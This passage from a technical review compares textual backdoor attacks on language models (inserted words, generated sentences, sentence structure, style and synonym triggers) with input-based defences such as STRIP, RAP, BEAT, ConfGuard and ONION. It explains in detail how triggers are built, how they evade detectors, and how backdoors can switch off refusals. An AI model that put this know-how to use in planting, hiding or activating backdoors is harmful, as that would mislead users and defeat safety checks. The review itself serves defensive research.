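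Zhang and colleagues compared TrojanLM with a simpler attack that scatters the same seed words at random through the passage. The table shows the success rates of both attacks, and for text completion it shows the share of toxic responses. They used BERT for the comment and question tasks, and GPT-2 for text completion.

| Task and user's training | One word, scattered | One word, in a sentence | Two words, scattered | Two words, in a sentence |
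|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comment labelled toxic, partial | 49.0% | 99.3% | 82.3–93.0% | 94.5–94.8% |
| Toxic comment labelled harmless, partial | 71.0% | 98.5% | 96.8–97.8% | 96.8–97.3% |
| Answer taken from the inserted text, full | 72.2% | 83.0% | 69.4–70.2% | 87.9–92.5% |
| Toxic completion, partial | 86.0% | 97.0% | 89.6–89.8% | 94.0–94.9% |
| Toxic completion, full | 47.3% | 73.7% | 60.1–69.9% | 78.8–79.8% |

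Zhang and colleagues think that a fluent sentence can activate a backdoor more reliably than scattered words because it amplifies the pattern that the network learns. The advantage is large for single-word triggers and in question answering, but it disappears when two trigger words are used to pass off a toxic comment as harmless. The main benefit for the attacker is probably concealment. STRIP and Neural Cleanse, two image-based detectors that Zhang and colleagues adapted for text, caught scattered words more often than generated sentences, except in some tests with XLNet.

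Users could detect the backdoor from a model's accuracy on clean inputs only when the attacker lacked suitable data. With suitable data, the backdoored question-answering models gave exactly the right answer to 79% to 81% of clean questions, within one percentage point of models without a backdoor. When the attacker had only news articles and the user's questions were about Wikipedia, the attack succeeded at least 95.8% of the time, but the share of exact answers on clean questions fell from 80% to 58–59%. Any user who compared this with a published score would reject the model. A similar mismatch did less harm in toxicity detection, where an attacker with only tweets succeeded on Wikipedia comments at least 89.5% of the time and the model still classified about 91% of clean comments correctly.

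An attacker who doesn't know which of two tasks the user will choose can train for both. With this training, the attack's success rate stayed above 92% in question answering, but the attack made the model label harmless comments "toxic" less than half the time. Unlike NeuBA, TrojanLM therefore requires the attacker to know roughly what the user will do.

### What readers noticed

Zhang and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge the generated sentences. They took 20 pairs of neighbouring sentences from the web and collected at least 20 ratings, from 1 to 5, for each version of the second sentence. The table gives the average ratings, with standard deviations (how widely the ratings spread) after the ± sign.

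| Second sentence | Fluency | Fit to context |
|---|---|---|
| Original human sentence | 3.77 ± 1.18 | 2.98 ± 1.46 |
| Original with random changes | 2.81 ± 1.29 | not rated |
| Written by ordinary GPT-2 | 3.67 ± 1.30 | 3.29 ± 1.44 |
| Written by TrojanLM's generator | 3.84 ± 1.18 | 3.54 ± 1.36 |

Zhang and colleagues measured a difference of 0.07 in fluency between human and generated sentences, but with about 400 ratings for each kind, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.08. The gap in fit to context is too large to be explained by chance differences between ratings, but it is based on only 20 passages. Oddly, workers also thought the sentence that really came next fitted worse than either machine's sentence. They may have favoured sentences that repeat the topic, which human writers often don't do.

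This test was also easier for the generator than a real attack, because the seed words came from the human sentence it was replacing and so already suited the passage. Fitting an attacker's chosen words, such as "frozen" and "forest", into a paragraph about eye damage is harder, and the results in the paper's examples are noticeably stranger. The ratings support the claim that the generator writes fluently, but they don't show that readers would overlook its triggers.

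Another group of workers judged whether the inserted sentence changed the correct answer. If it did, the model's new answer could be right and shouldn't count as a success for the attack. Workers changed their answer for 16% of comments and 21% of question-answering passages, with standard deviations of 37 and 28 points. The samples were again small (40 comments and 20 passages). The sentence usually left the meaning intact, but some of the attack's reported successes may be cases where a human would also have changed the answer.

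### Sentence structure as a trigger

*Hidden Killer* criticises TrojanLM because the seed words appear in every triggered passage, forming a constant pattern that a defender can find. The search method that Qi and colleagues cite works by inspecting the poisoned training data, so the objection hardly applies to someone who only downloads the model.

One attack uses the structure of a sentence as the trigger instead of inserting fixed words. An automatic paraphraser rewrites the text so that it opens with a subordinate clause, followed by the subject and predicate. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The network trains on such sentences with the attacker's label and learns to give that label to sentences with this structure, whatever they are about.

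Qi and colleagues chose a structure that only 0.01% of the sentences in their film-review data had. When they tried the most common structure, which 32% of the sentences shared, the attack success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.9% and clean accuracy from 90.4% to 86.6%, because the network had trouble telling triggered sentences from normal ones. A common structure therefore has the same problem as a common word, and the attacker again has to choose a rare one.

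Even after further fine-tuning on clean data, BERT gave the attacker's label to 91.5% of film reviews, 99.0% of offensive posts and 99.5% of news items that contained the rare structure. Its accuracy on clean text stayed within two percentage points of that of a model without the backdoor. Rare-word triggers worked on 94% to 100% of inputs in the same tasks, so the rare structure was only slightly less effective.

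People hardly noticed the trigger. Their F1 score for spotting the 40 altered sentences in a test of 200 was 9.9. Guessing by coin toss would score about 29, so people must have accepted almost every sentence as human writing. Triggered sentences also had lower average perplexity than normal ones, at 187 against 224, while sentences with rare words averaged 302. The perplexity figure is biased in the attack's favour, however, because Qi and colleagues had used GPT-2 to discard paraphrases with very high perplexity and then used it again to measure the rest.

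Some of their published examples are clumsy. One paraphrase reads "That the film is less than 90 minutes, it doesn't matter", and another changed "fun" to "funny". The people in the test may have passed such sentences because film reviews on the web contain plenty of clumsy writing. Similar sentences might not pass in an attack on a medical or legal system.

### Writing style and synonyms

*Mind the Style of Text!*, by many of the same researchers, uses a writing style as the trigger. Qi and colleagues rewrote texts in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They picked the style that the network could most easily distinguish from normal text, which for film reviews was that of the Bible. They also trained the network to identify the rewritten examples, so that it would learn to detect a feature as abstract as style.

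The style trigger's attack success rate ranged from 90.2% to 98.0% across three tasks and three networks, including BERT, while inserted words and sentences succeeded more than 99% of the time in every case. The style trigger also lowered BERT's clean accuracy on film reviews by about three points. Its success depended heavily on the style chosen. The network could distinguish biblical text from normal text 94.7% of the time, and attacks using that style also succeeded 94.7% of the time. For tweets, the figures were 78.4% and 72.3%.

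People's F1 score for spotting biblical sentences was 15.1. Together with their score for normal sentences, this corresponds to catching four of the 40 altered sentences and wrongly flagging nine of the 160 normal ones. Such a low detection rate is surprising, because one of the rewritten film reviews praises "a mighty work of the lord". But the people were asked whether a machine had distorted the sentence, rather than whether it belonged in a film review. *Hidden Killer* used the same question, so neither test measures how well a moderator who knows what normal input looks like would spot altered sentences.

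*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) makes the general point that text with low perplexity and few errors can still look out of place in its dataset. A distinctive style, such as that of the Bible, may work better as a trigger but is also easier to spot, so the attacker has to look for a style that is distinctive enough to work without being conspicuous.

Changes of meaning are a more serious problem for the reported success rates. If rewriting turns a negative review into a positive one, a model that answers "positive" is right, yet the test counts this as a successful attack. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may change the correct label in this way. The style paper provides some evidence for this from a separate experiment without backdoors. Qi and colleagues collected 200 rewrites that had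 changed a model's answer, and human judges found that only 49.5% kept the original sentiment. Rewrites selected this way are not a fair sample, but they show that the rewriting program can alter what a review means. Some of the reported success rate of 90% or more is therefore probably not due to the backdoor.

Several groups had similar ideas at about the same time. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022) also uses style as the trigger, and argues that added words distort a sentence's meaning and give defenders something to remove. ONION, a defence that deletes words that do not fit the sentence, barely weakened the structure and style triggers, which supports this argument.

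Another approach replaces words with synonyms, so the sentence keeps its structure and nearly all of its meaning. A single synonym is too common in ordinary text to serve as a trigger, so the trigger has to be a combination of substitutions. The survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) describes learned word substitution, in which a second network chooses the replacements. The attacker trains this network together with the backdoored model, adjusting its choices until they reliably produce the label the attacker wants.

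This joint training makes the attack much more successful. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023), learned substitutions succeeded on 92.25% of film reviews, while simple synonym swaps typically succeeded on about 59%. The paper's defence looks for words with an unusually large influence on the output. It reduced the learned attack's success by less than three percentage points, probably because the substitutes fit their context and the effect is spread across them.

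All three approaches require the attacker to rewrite the input. This is no obstacle for a spammer, who writes the message anyway. But an attacker who wants to disrupt the processing of someone else's document can more easily add a sentence than rewrite the whole text, so TrojanLM suits that attacker better. Its seed words can also be words that victims are likely to use, like the company names that Kurita and colleagues tested.

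### What newer language models change

TrojanLM needed a specially trained generator, and the structure and style attacks relied on specialised rewriting programs. A current chat model can do either job, so writing a trigger that fits its context now takes little effort. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* used large language models to write style triggers in 2023. Its attacks are "clean-label", meaning the poisoned training examples keep their correct labels, so a person checking the labels finds no mistakes.

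Triggers based on style or sentence structure are stealthier than inserted words but less effective, as *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) notes and the 2021 results also suggest. A network learns an inserted word such as "cf" more easily than a writing style. Researchers have tried to make the stealthier triggers more effective by changing either the trigger or the training. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer* with the subjunctive mood to give the network a stronger signal. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) changed the training so that some of the network's attention heads (components that control how much each word affects the others) concentrate on the trigger. With this change, TrojanLM and several other attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time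 against BERT on film reviews, at every proportion of poisoned data that Lyu tried.

Research on style triggers continues. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) replaces conspicuous styles with subtle style attributes, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) applies style triggers to large language models.

Newer models may also help defenders recognise triggers. A current model can judge whether a sentence makes sense, which a perplexity score doesn't show, and it would probably flag a sentence about frozen light falling over a forest. But an attacker with access to the same model wouldn't write that sentence. Flawless grammar may be a more lasting clue. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* notes that in some settings it can reveal that a machine wrote the text. This clue might help with casual posts full of typing errors,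 but not with news or legal documents, and it will flag many honest people who use a chat model to polish their writing.

Researchers have been slow to test defences against newer triggers. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) includes the 2021 structure and style attacks in its tests. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses rare tokens, a fixed phrase and the *Hidden Killer* structure. Reusing the same attacks makes it easier to compare new defences with older ones, but a defence that stops a rare token and a clause beginning with "when" may still miss a trigger that a 2026 model wrote to fit the surrounding text.

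## Detecting triggers by disturbing the input

Even a trigger that reads like ordinary text has to override the rest of the input. When a network classifies a clean film review, it relies on many words, and its answer will often change if someone replaces half of them. If the review contains a trigger, the answer depends mostly on the trigger, so changing the other words should make little difference. A user can test for this without knowing the trigger, by disturbing each incoming input and checking how the network's answers change. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) divides methods for detecting triggered inputs into those that rely on disturbing the input and those that rely on perplexity.

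### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed a test of this kind for images, called *STRIP* (short for "strong intentional perturbation"), which later papers often use for comparison. When a new picture arrives, a program makes $N$ copies, blends each with a different clean picture from the user's own collection, and runs the blends through the network. In one example, a handwritten 8 was blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the network's predictions varied widely. When the 8 also carried the trigger, a small square in the corner, the network classified every blend as a 7, as the attacker intended.

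For the $n$-th blend, the network assigns a probability $y_i$ to each of $M$ classes. The program computes the entropy of these probabilities and averages it over all the blends:

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n$$

It flags the picture if $H$ is at or below a chosen boundary.

With two classes, a trigger that holds every blend at 0.99 gives an $H$ of about 0.08 bits. A clean input whose blends all come out near 0.6 gives about 0.97 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the values are 0.06 and 0.67.)

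The formula measures how certain the network is about each blend, not whether all the blends get the same answer. If the network rated half the blends 99% "positive" and the other half 99% "negative", $H$ would still be 0.08 bits, and the program would flag a clean input. The test therefore works only if blending makes the network unsure about clean inputs.

The user can set the boundary with clean pictures alone. They compute $H$ for a sample of clean pictures, treat the values as normally distributed, and choose the value that only 1% of clean pictures would fall below, which gives an expected false positive rate of 1%.

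Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, with 100 blends per picture. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered picture in four combinations and 98.15% in the fifth, the square on handwritten digits. Clean digits had an average entropy of only about 0.2 bits, compared with about 1 bit for the small photographs in CIFAR10, so the entropy gap between clean and triggered inputs was smaller.

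The test is also fast. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate clean from triggered pictures completely, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. It uses only the network's output probabilities, so it works without access to the weights.

STRIP is weak against triggers that work only on certain kinds of picture. Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the network label pictures from seven classes, including aeroplanes and frogs, as "horse". When the trigger was added, the backdoor succeeded on 98.2% of pictures from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ship pictures and 12.4% of truck pictures. They concluded that STRIP can't reliably detect such a trigger unless the user already has examples of pictures containing it.

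They also tried an attack aimed at STRIP, which trained the network to give uncertain predictions on blends that contain the trigger. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of unblended pictures, and clean and triggered pictures had similar entropies. But the entropy of clean pictures rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A user who checked the clean values would notice this, although a more careful attacker might be able to avoid the rise.

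### From pictures to text

Words can't be overlaid like images, so a text version of STRIP has to replace or rearrange them. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) replaced 70% of the words in each copy of the input with the most characteristic words from another text, to make the disturbance as strong as possible.

Film reviews needed an extra step because they have only two classes. About half of randomly chosen reviews share the sentiment of the review being tested, so their words probably do little to disturb it. When Gao and colleagues took replacement words only from reviews of the opposite class, the true positive rate rose from 89.7% to 98.0%, at a false positive rate of 3%.

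The table shows how the true positive rate depends on the number of false alarms the user accepts. The film-review row uses words from the opposite class. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Task and network | 3% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 98.0% | 92.9% | 80.1% |
| Consumer complaints, LSTM | 96.5% | 80.4% | 63.1% |
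| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 99.9% | 93.9% | 86.9% |

These results are good at a 3% false alarm rate, but they get worse quickly as the user demands a lower one. The triggers also suited the method because they were long, with seven words in a 100-word review and ten in a 150-word complaint. If each word has a 70% chance of replacement, all seven trigger words disappear from only about 8% of the copies, and all ten from about 3%. A one-word trigger would disappear from 70% of the copies, which would then look like disturbed clean text.

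### STRIP against context-aware triggers

Zhang and colleagues tested STRIP on their TrojanLM attack, which writes a new sentence around the attacker's seed words for each passage. They built their own mixing procedure, which drops each word of the input with a probability of 50%, cuts the remaining text into three to five pieces, and inserts these in order into a clean reference text. One sample mixture starts "Since the UN's The Security creation".

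They ran the test on 400 clean and triggered comments in the toxicity task, with the false positive rate set at 5%. For comparison, they used the simpler attack that scatters the same seed words at random. The table gives true positive rates. (The paper refers to "toxic" and "non-toxic" once as inputs and once as targets. The table takes them as the label the attacker wants.)

| Network and seed words | "Non-toxic", scattered | "Non-toxic", in a sentence | "Toxic", scattered | "Toxic", in a sentence |
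|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, noun | 90.3% | 43.5% | 65.8% | 5.5% |
| BERT, noun and verb | 91.9% | 44.1% | 76.5% | 58.8% |
| BERT, noun and adjective | 95.0% | 55.8% | 80.5% | 70.9% |
| XLNet, noun | 66.5% | 52.0% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
| XLNet, noun and verb | 58.5% | 39.3% | 21.8% | 46.0% |
| XLNet, noun and adjective | 46.8% | 67.0% | 21.2% | 47.7% |

On BERT, STRIP caught fewer generated sentences than scattered words in every comparison. Its worst result was 5.5%, for a single noun and the "toxic" label, which is only slightly better than flagging 5% of all comments at random.

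On XLNet, the pattern reversed in four of the six comparisons, including all three with the "toxic" label, so fluent sentences don't always weaken STRIP. STRIP's results on XLNet were mediocre for both attacks, with no rate above 67%.

Zhang and colleagues say only that the low rates on BERT may be because TrojanLM's sentences are highly evasive, which hardly explains them. A more specific explanation is that the mixing breaks the trigger. If the backdoor responds to a whole sentence, cutting up that sentence and dropping half its words may leave too little to activate the backdoor. The network's prediction for the mixture then becomes uncertain, as it would with clean text.

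A trigger that requires two words should be even easier to break. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, a single seed word remains in half of the mixtures, but both words of a pair remain in only a quarter. Suppose a mixture has an entropy of 0.08 bits if the trigger remains intact and 0.97 bits if it doesn't. The average is then about 0.53 bits for a one-word trigger and 0.75 bits for a two-word trigger, so the two-word trigger is harder to distinguish from clean text.

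*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) provides some evidence that mixing can break triggers. It measured this effect and found that triggers which weaken quickly under disturbance have entropies like those of clean inputs. But TrojanLM's results only partly fit the explanation. On XLNet, STRIP usually caught two-word triggers less often than single nouns, as the calculation predicts. On BERT it caught them more often, whether they were scattered or in sentences. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated pattern of two-word triggers, but they did not test the idea.

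The training method may explain this. For two-word triggers, they also trained the network on sentences that contained only one of the words and were labelled with the correct answer. This may have taught BERT to rely on the seed words rather than the surrounding sentence, so that it still gave a very certain answer when both words survived in a mixture. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why XLNet behaved differently.

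### What the false alarms cost

Suppose 100 of 100,000 comments contain a single-noun TrojanLM trigger, and the attacker wants them to pass as non-toxic. STRIP's true positive rate on BERT is 43.5%, so it detects about 44 of them and misses 56. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean comments, so fewer than one in 100 flagged comments contains a trigger.

If the attacker used scattered words as the trigger, the same test would catch 90 of the 100 but still flag 4,995 clean comments. It would catch only five or six if the attacker used generated sentences to get harmless comments labelled toxic.

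How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to flagged comments. If people have to read them all, 5,000 a day is a lot of work to find 44 with triggers. Sending them to a second model from an unrelated source would take little extra computation, because only 5% of the traffic is flagged. This wouldn't help with the 56 comments STRIP misses, though.

### RAP

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *RAP* that STRIP can destroy the trigger it is supposed to detect. The share of words STRIP replaces is also the chance that it removes a single trigger word, and replacing words in the middle of a trigger sentence can also deactivate the backdoor. Their method, robustness-aware perturbation, keeps every word of the input and adds one.

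The user first chooses a label to protect, such as "not spam", because an attacker is likely to want that label. They then take a rare word and adjust only its embedding. The aim is to make the word lower the probability of the protected label by a moderate amount when it appears in a clean input. Write $p(x)$ for that probability on input $x$, and $x + \hat{t}$ for the same input with the special word at the front. The change is

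$$\delta(x) = p(x) - p(x + \hat{t})$$

The user adjusts the embedding to reduce the average, over clean examples with the protected label, of

$$\lambda\,[c_{low} - \delta(x)]^+ + [\delta(x) - c_{up}]^+$$

Here $[z]^+$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term. That term penalises a drop smaller than $c_{low}$, for example 0.1. The second term penalises a drop larger than $c_{up}$, because a word with too large an effect might also change the model's answer to triggered inputs.

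When the model is in use, the program takes every input that receives the protected label and runs it again with the special word added. Suppose the threshold is a drop of 0.1. If a clean positive review goes from 0.95 to 0.80, the drop is 0.15 and the review passes. If a triggered review goes from 0.99 to 0.98, the drop is 0.01 and the program flags it. As with STRIP, the user sets the threshold from clean examples.

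The method relies on the strength of ordinary backdoors. An attacker trains the network to give one label to any text that contains the trigger, and Yang and colleagues argue that this makes the trigger unusually resistant to added words. To test this, they inserted a trigger word into texts made of random words. One kind of backdoored network gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of these texts, and another kind gave it to almost 100%.

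The table gives the true positive rates of RAP and STRIP on BERT at a false positive rate of about 1%, with only one trigger word or sentence inserted per input.

| Dataset | Rare word, STRIP | Rare word, RAP | Fixed sentence, STRIP | Fixed sentence, RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 96.1% | 99.8% | 72.2% | 98.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 68.6% | 100% | 69.0% | 99.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 100% |
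| Abusive tweets | 89.3% | 100% | 70.2% | 100% |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 27.2% | 100% | 17.2% | 99.9% |

RAP did better in every case, and the gap was largest on toxic comments. Its weakest result in these tests was 90.3%, also on toxic comments, against an attack that changes only the embedding of a rare trigger word. It was also faster because it makes two predictions per input instead of $N + 1$. ONION, which deletes ill-fitting words, has to run a language model roughly once per word.

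RAP also worked after a user had fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data. It caught between 91.1% and 99.4% of inputs with triggers that Kurita and colleagues' method had planted, and at least 97.8% of inputs whose trigger was a fixed sentence. The false positive rate stayed between 1% and 1.4%.

In the earlier example of 100,000 comments, a detector that matched RAP's best results would catch nearly all 100 triggered comments and flag at most about 1,000 clean ones. This is a large improvement, but roughly ten of every eleven flagged comments would still be clean.

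These results cover only triggers that are fixed words or sentences. Yang and colleagues say that attacks whose trigger varies with the input, including TrojanLM, might evade RAP, because the reasoning behind it assumes a fixed trigger. They argue that the reasoning still applies if each triggered input contains one example from a family of triggers, but they report no test of this. Their mathematical argument that a suitable word exists also assumes that the trigger changes the model's answer for every input outside the protected class. A style trigger that works 90% of the time doesn't meet that condition, although RAP might still detect many of the inputs that use it.

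Yang and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train the network to be as robust on clean inputs as on triggered ones, which would remove the difference that RAP measures. Unlike STRIP, which needs only the output probabilities, RAP needs access to the weights, so a user who reaches a model only through a company's interface can't use it.

A defence can also disturb the model instead of the input. BDMMT, for example, tests inputs on altered versions of the model, and the 2025 survey reports that it has worked against style triggers as well as character, word and sentence triggers.

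### Models that generate text

STRIP and RAP were designed for networks that choose from a short list of labels. A language model that writes an answer chooses one token after another from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and two good answers to the same question can differ in every word. A defence therefore has no single class probability to watch. Running the model many times per request also takes a lot of computation when each answer is long. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives both as reasons why defences built for classifiers transfer poorly to such models.

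The simplest adaptation is to measure the entropy of only the first token in the answer. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tried this on a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by particular words, using 15 copies of each input with random clean text added. For short inputs, the entropy was close to that of a clean model, so STRIP had little to detect. For longer ones, it fell almost to zero because the added text pushed the copies past the length that activates the backdoor. This showed that the model was backdoored, but using the test to decide which inputs to block would cause false alarms, because the added text created the trigger in inputs that hadn't contained it.

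A backdoor can also raise entropy instead of lowering it. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) applied STRIP to LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a large model to adapt it to a task. It scored whole adapters rather than single inputs, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. STRIP's average entropy scored 0%. Because STRIP treats lower entropy as more suspicious, this means that every backdoored adapter had higher entropy than every clean one.

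The share of the same disturbed inputs that the model classified as benign perfectly separated the clean adapters from the backdoored ones. The usual rule, however, would have led a user to trust the backdoored adapters and reject the clean ones. The paper recommends checking which direction indicates a backdoor for each new task and base model before using STRIP. This is sensible advice for a researcher who has both clean and backdoored adapters, but a user who has downloaded one suspicious adapter has nothing to compare it with.

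Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, studied backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. The model normally declines harmful requests but complies when they contain the trigger. Its output varies with the request, so there is no fixed target text or label to look for.

Researchers tested two ways of disturbing the request. One deletes its words one at a time, and the other translates it into another language and back. Both then measure how much the meaning of the model's answer changes. This reverses STRIP's logic. If the disturbance destroys the trigger, the answer should switch from compliance to refusal, so a large change is suspicious.

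Yi and colleagues compared these tests with their own method, BEAT, at a false positive rate of 5%. They used three models backdoored through poisoned fine-tuning data and five publicly released models backdoored through poisoned human feedback. The table gives average true positive rates on AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, two collections of harmful requests.

| Source of the backdoor and test requests | Deletion | Translation | BEAT |
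|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data, AdvBench | 37.0% | 48.7% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning data, MaliciousInstruct | 25.7% | 38.1% | 100% |
| Human feedback, AdvBench | 19.8% | 31.4% | 100% |
| Human feedback, MaliciousInstruct | 29.8% | 76.0% | 100% |

Deletion and translation each caught nothing in some settings. Yi and colleagues explain that deletion works only if the trigger is a single token, and translation works only if rewording removes the trigger. Deletion is also slow, because it runs the model once for every word in the request.

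BEAT leaves the incoming request intact and uses it to disturb something else. The user picks a harmful request $p$, called the probe, which the model reliably refuses. For each incoming request $x$, the program asks the model to answer the probe with $x$ attached. If $x$ is clean, the model still refuses. If $x$ contains the trigger, the refusals become much rarer. The program flags $x$ when

$$D\big(M(\cdot \mid p),\; M(\cdot \mid p + x)\big) > \varepsilon$$

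$M(\cdot \mid p)$ is the range of answers the model gives to the probe alone, $D$ is the distance between two such ranges, and $\varepsilon$ is the threshold. To estimate the distance, the program samples ten answers from each range and compares the meaning of their first ten words, since a refusal normally comes at the start. The method needs only the model's text output, so it also works on models available only through an interface. Yi and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5-turbo.

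BEAT's results are impressive, but each test contained only 100 triggered requests, and a method that catches all 100 could still have a true detection rate of about 97%. BEAT was somewhat weaker when the trigger was a sentence structure, probably because attaching the request to the probe alters that structure. Its AUROC on these triggers was 93.7% with one probe and 96.5% with three. Translation scored 65.5%, and deletion scored 44.6%, which is worse than guessing.

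BEAT's main limitation is that it detects only backdoors that affect refusals. If a trigger makes a model recommend a certain product or insert a security flaw into code, the model may still refuse the probe. The probe works so well because the user already knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

ConfGuard, like STRIP, looks for unusual certainty, but it doesn't disturb the input. Wang and colleagues found that a backdoored model writes the attacker's fixed text with extremely high confidence in every token, because that text appeared so often in its training data. Ordinary text contains points where several continuations are plausible, and confidence drops there. ConfGuard flags an answer if more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. It checks while the model is writing, so it adds almost no delay.

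In tests on three models with seven or eight billion weights, the reported true positive rates were near 100%, with very few false positives in most cases, including for the structure and style triggers of 2021. The type of trigger matters little because the program checks only the output. But the same reasoning suggests that a model may also assign very high probabilities to the words of a well-known poem or a standard software licence, which also appear many times in its training data. A user who often needs such text could get more false alarms than these tests suggest.

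ConfGuard also depends on the attacker wanting the model to output one fixed text, which in the main tests was a command that downloads and runs a program. A backdoored coding model that writes a slightly different vulnerability into each program might never produce a long run of near-certain tokens.

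## Detecting triggers by finding words that do not fit

STRIP, RAP and ConfGuard all check an input by observing how the suspect network responds to it. A user can also look for the trigger in the text before passing it to the suspect network. A string like "cf" in the middle of a film review looks odd to a person, and a language model from a trusted source can detect it.

### How ONION scores each word

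Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a defence on this idea. GPT-2 computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole text. The program then deletes one word at a time and computes $p_i$, the perplexity of the text without word $i$. Each word gets a suspicion score:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

A word gets a large positive score if the text reads much more fluently without it. The program drops every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the suspect network. The user sets the threshold as low as possible without losing accuracy on clean examples. The method works without knowledge of the trigger or access to the network's weights.

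Qi and colleagues give the example "I really love cf this 3D movie". The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose GPT-2 gives "cf" a probability of 1 in a million, the word after it 1 in 300 because the context has stopped making sense, and every other word 1 in 30. The perplexity of the seven words is about 185. Deleting "cf" lowers it to 30, so "cf" scores 155. Deleting "really" but keeping "cf" raises it to about 250, because "cf" has more weight in a shorter sentence, so "really" scores −65.

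Perplexity is an average over all the words, so a word's score depends heavily on the length of the text. With the same probabilities, "cf" would score about 15 among 30 ordinary words and only 2 among 200. This may be why ONION could not defend long IMDb reviews in the tests in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*. Longer texts also take more time, because ONION deletes each word in turn and runs GPT-2 each time. It took 1.52 seconds per text on average, about three times as long as that paper's own method.

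The scoring model also has to predict normal text in the user's field well. For program code, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same design but was trained on source code.

### Results on inserted words and sentences

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on an LSTM and BERT, with datasets of film reviews, offensive posts and news items. The attacks inserted rare words, more common words or one fixed sentence. On average, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point.

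The table shows how often attacks succeed, without and with ONION, on backdoored BERT models that a user has fine-tuned on clean data. The last row, for the sentence-structure trigger, comes from *Hidden Killer*, a paper by many of the researchers behind ONION.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 99.9% → 62.7% | 99.4% → 51.5% | 94.2% → 54.1% |
| Rare words, Kurita's method | 100% → 62.3% | 100% → 50.2% | 98.9% → 64.4% |
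| Words of medium frequency | 94.0% → 29.2% | 100% → 19.8% | 100% → 12.0% |
| Common words | 65.6% → 20.4% | 96.0% → 15.6% | 94.4% → 9.7% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.5% → 65.3% | 100% → 54.1% | 99.9% → 49.3% |
| Sentence structure | 91.5% → 91.3% | 99.0% → 98.0% | 99.5% → 94.3% |

Even against rare words, in theory the easiest triggers to detect, about half the attacks still worked. Qi and colleagues examined why in one case, a rare-word backdoor in BERT before any clean fine-tuning. ONION failed to delete the trigger from 222 of 912 film reviews, and the network gave all 222 the attacker's label. When ONION did delete the trigger, 18% of the reviews still got that label, some of them probably through ordinary mistakes. Overall, the attack succeeded on 38% of the reviews.

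ONION worked better against common trigger words than against rare ones. The reason isn't obvious, but the result suggests that a trigger word's rarity matters less than whether the word fits its context.

In the same case, ONION deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews. That false positive rate would be far too high for a service that used ONION to raise alarms, but silently deleting the words did little harm, since clean accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 90.0%. The deleted words were mostly rare, and one sentence lost "screen" along with the trigger "mn". Deleting one word usually doesn't change a review's sentiment, but deleting the name of an unusual medicine might make a question about it impossible to answer, so the same edits could do much more harm in a system that answers questions.

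### Why a fluent sentence survives

The same calculation gives a very different result for a context-aware trigger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each word in a 20-word passage has a probability of 1 in 30. The attacker adds a fluent ten-word sentence containing two seed words, such as "frozen" and "forest". The seed words each have a probability of 1 in 500, and the other eight words each have a probability of 1 in 30.

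| Deletion | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed word | 36.2 | 33.1 | 3.1 |
| One seed word, if the gap makes the next word ten times less likely | 36.2 | 35.8 | 0.4 |
| One ordinary word | 36.2 | 36.4 | −0.2 |
| The whole added sentence | 36.2 | 30.0 | 6.2 |

In a text of this length, "cf" would score about 15. A seed word scores at most 3, as would any mildly surprising name in a clean text, so a threshold low enough to catch the seed words would also delete many names. An attacker can also defeat a word-by-word test by designing an insertion so that deleting any one of its words hardly improves the text.

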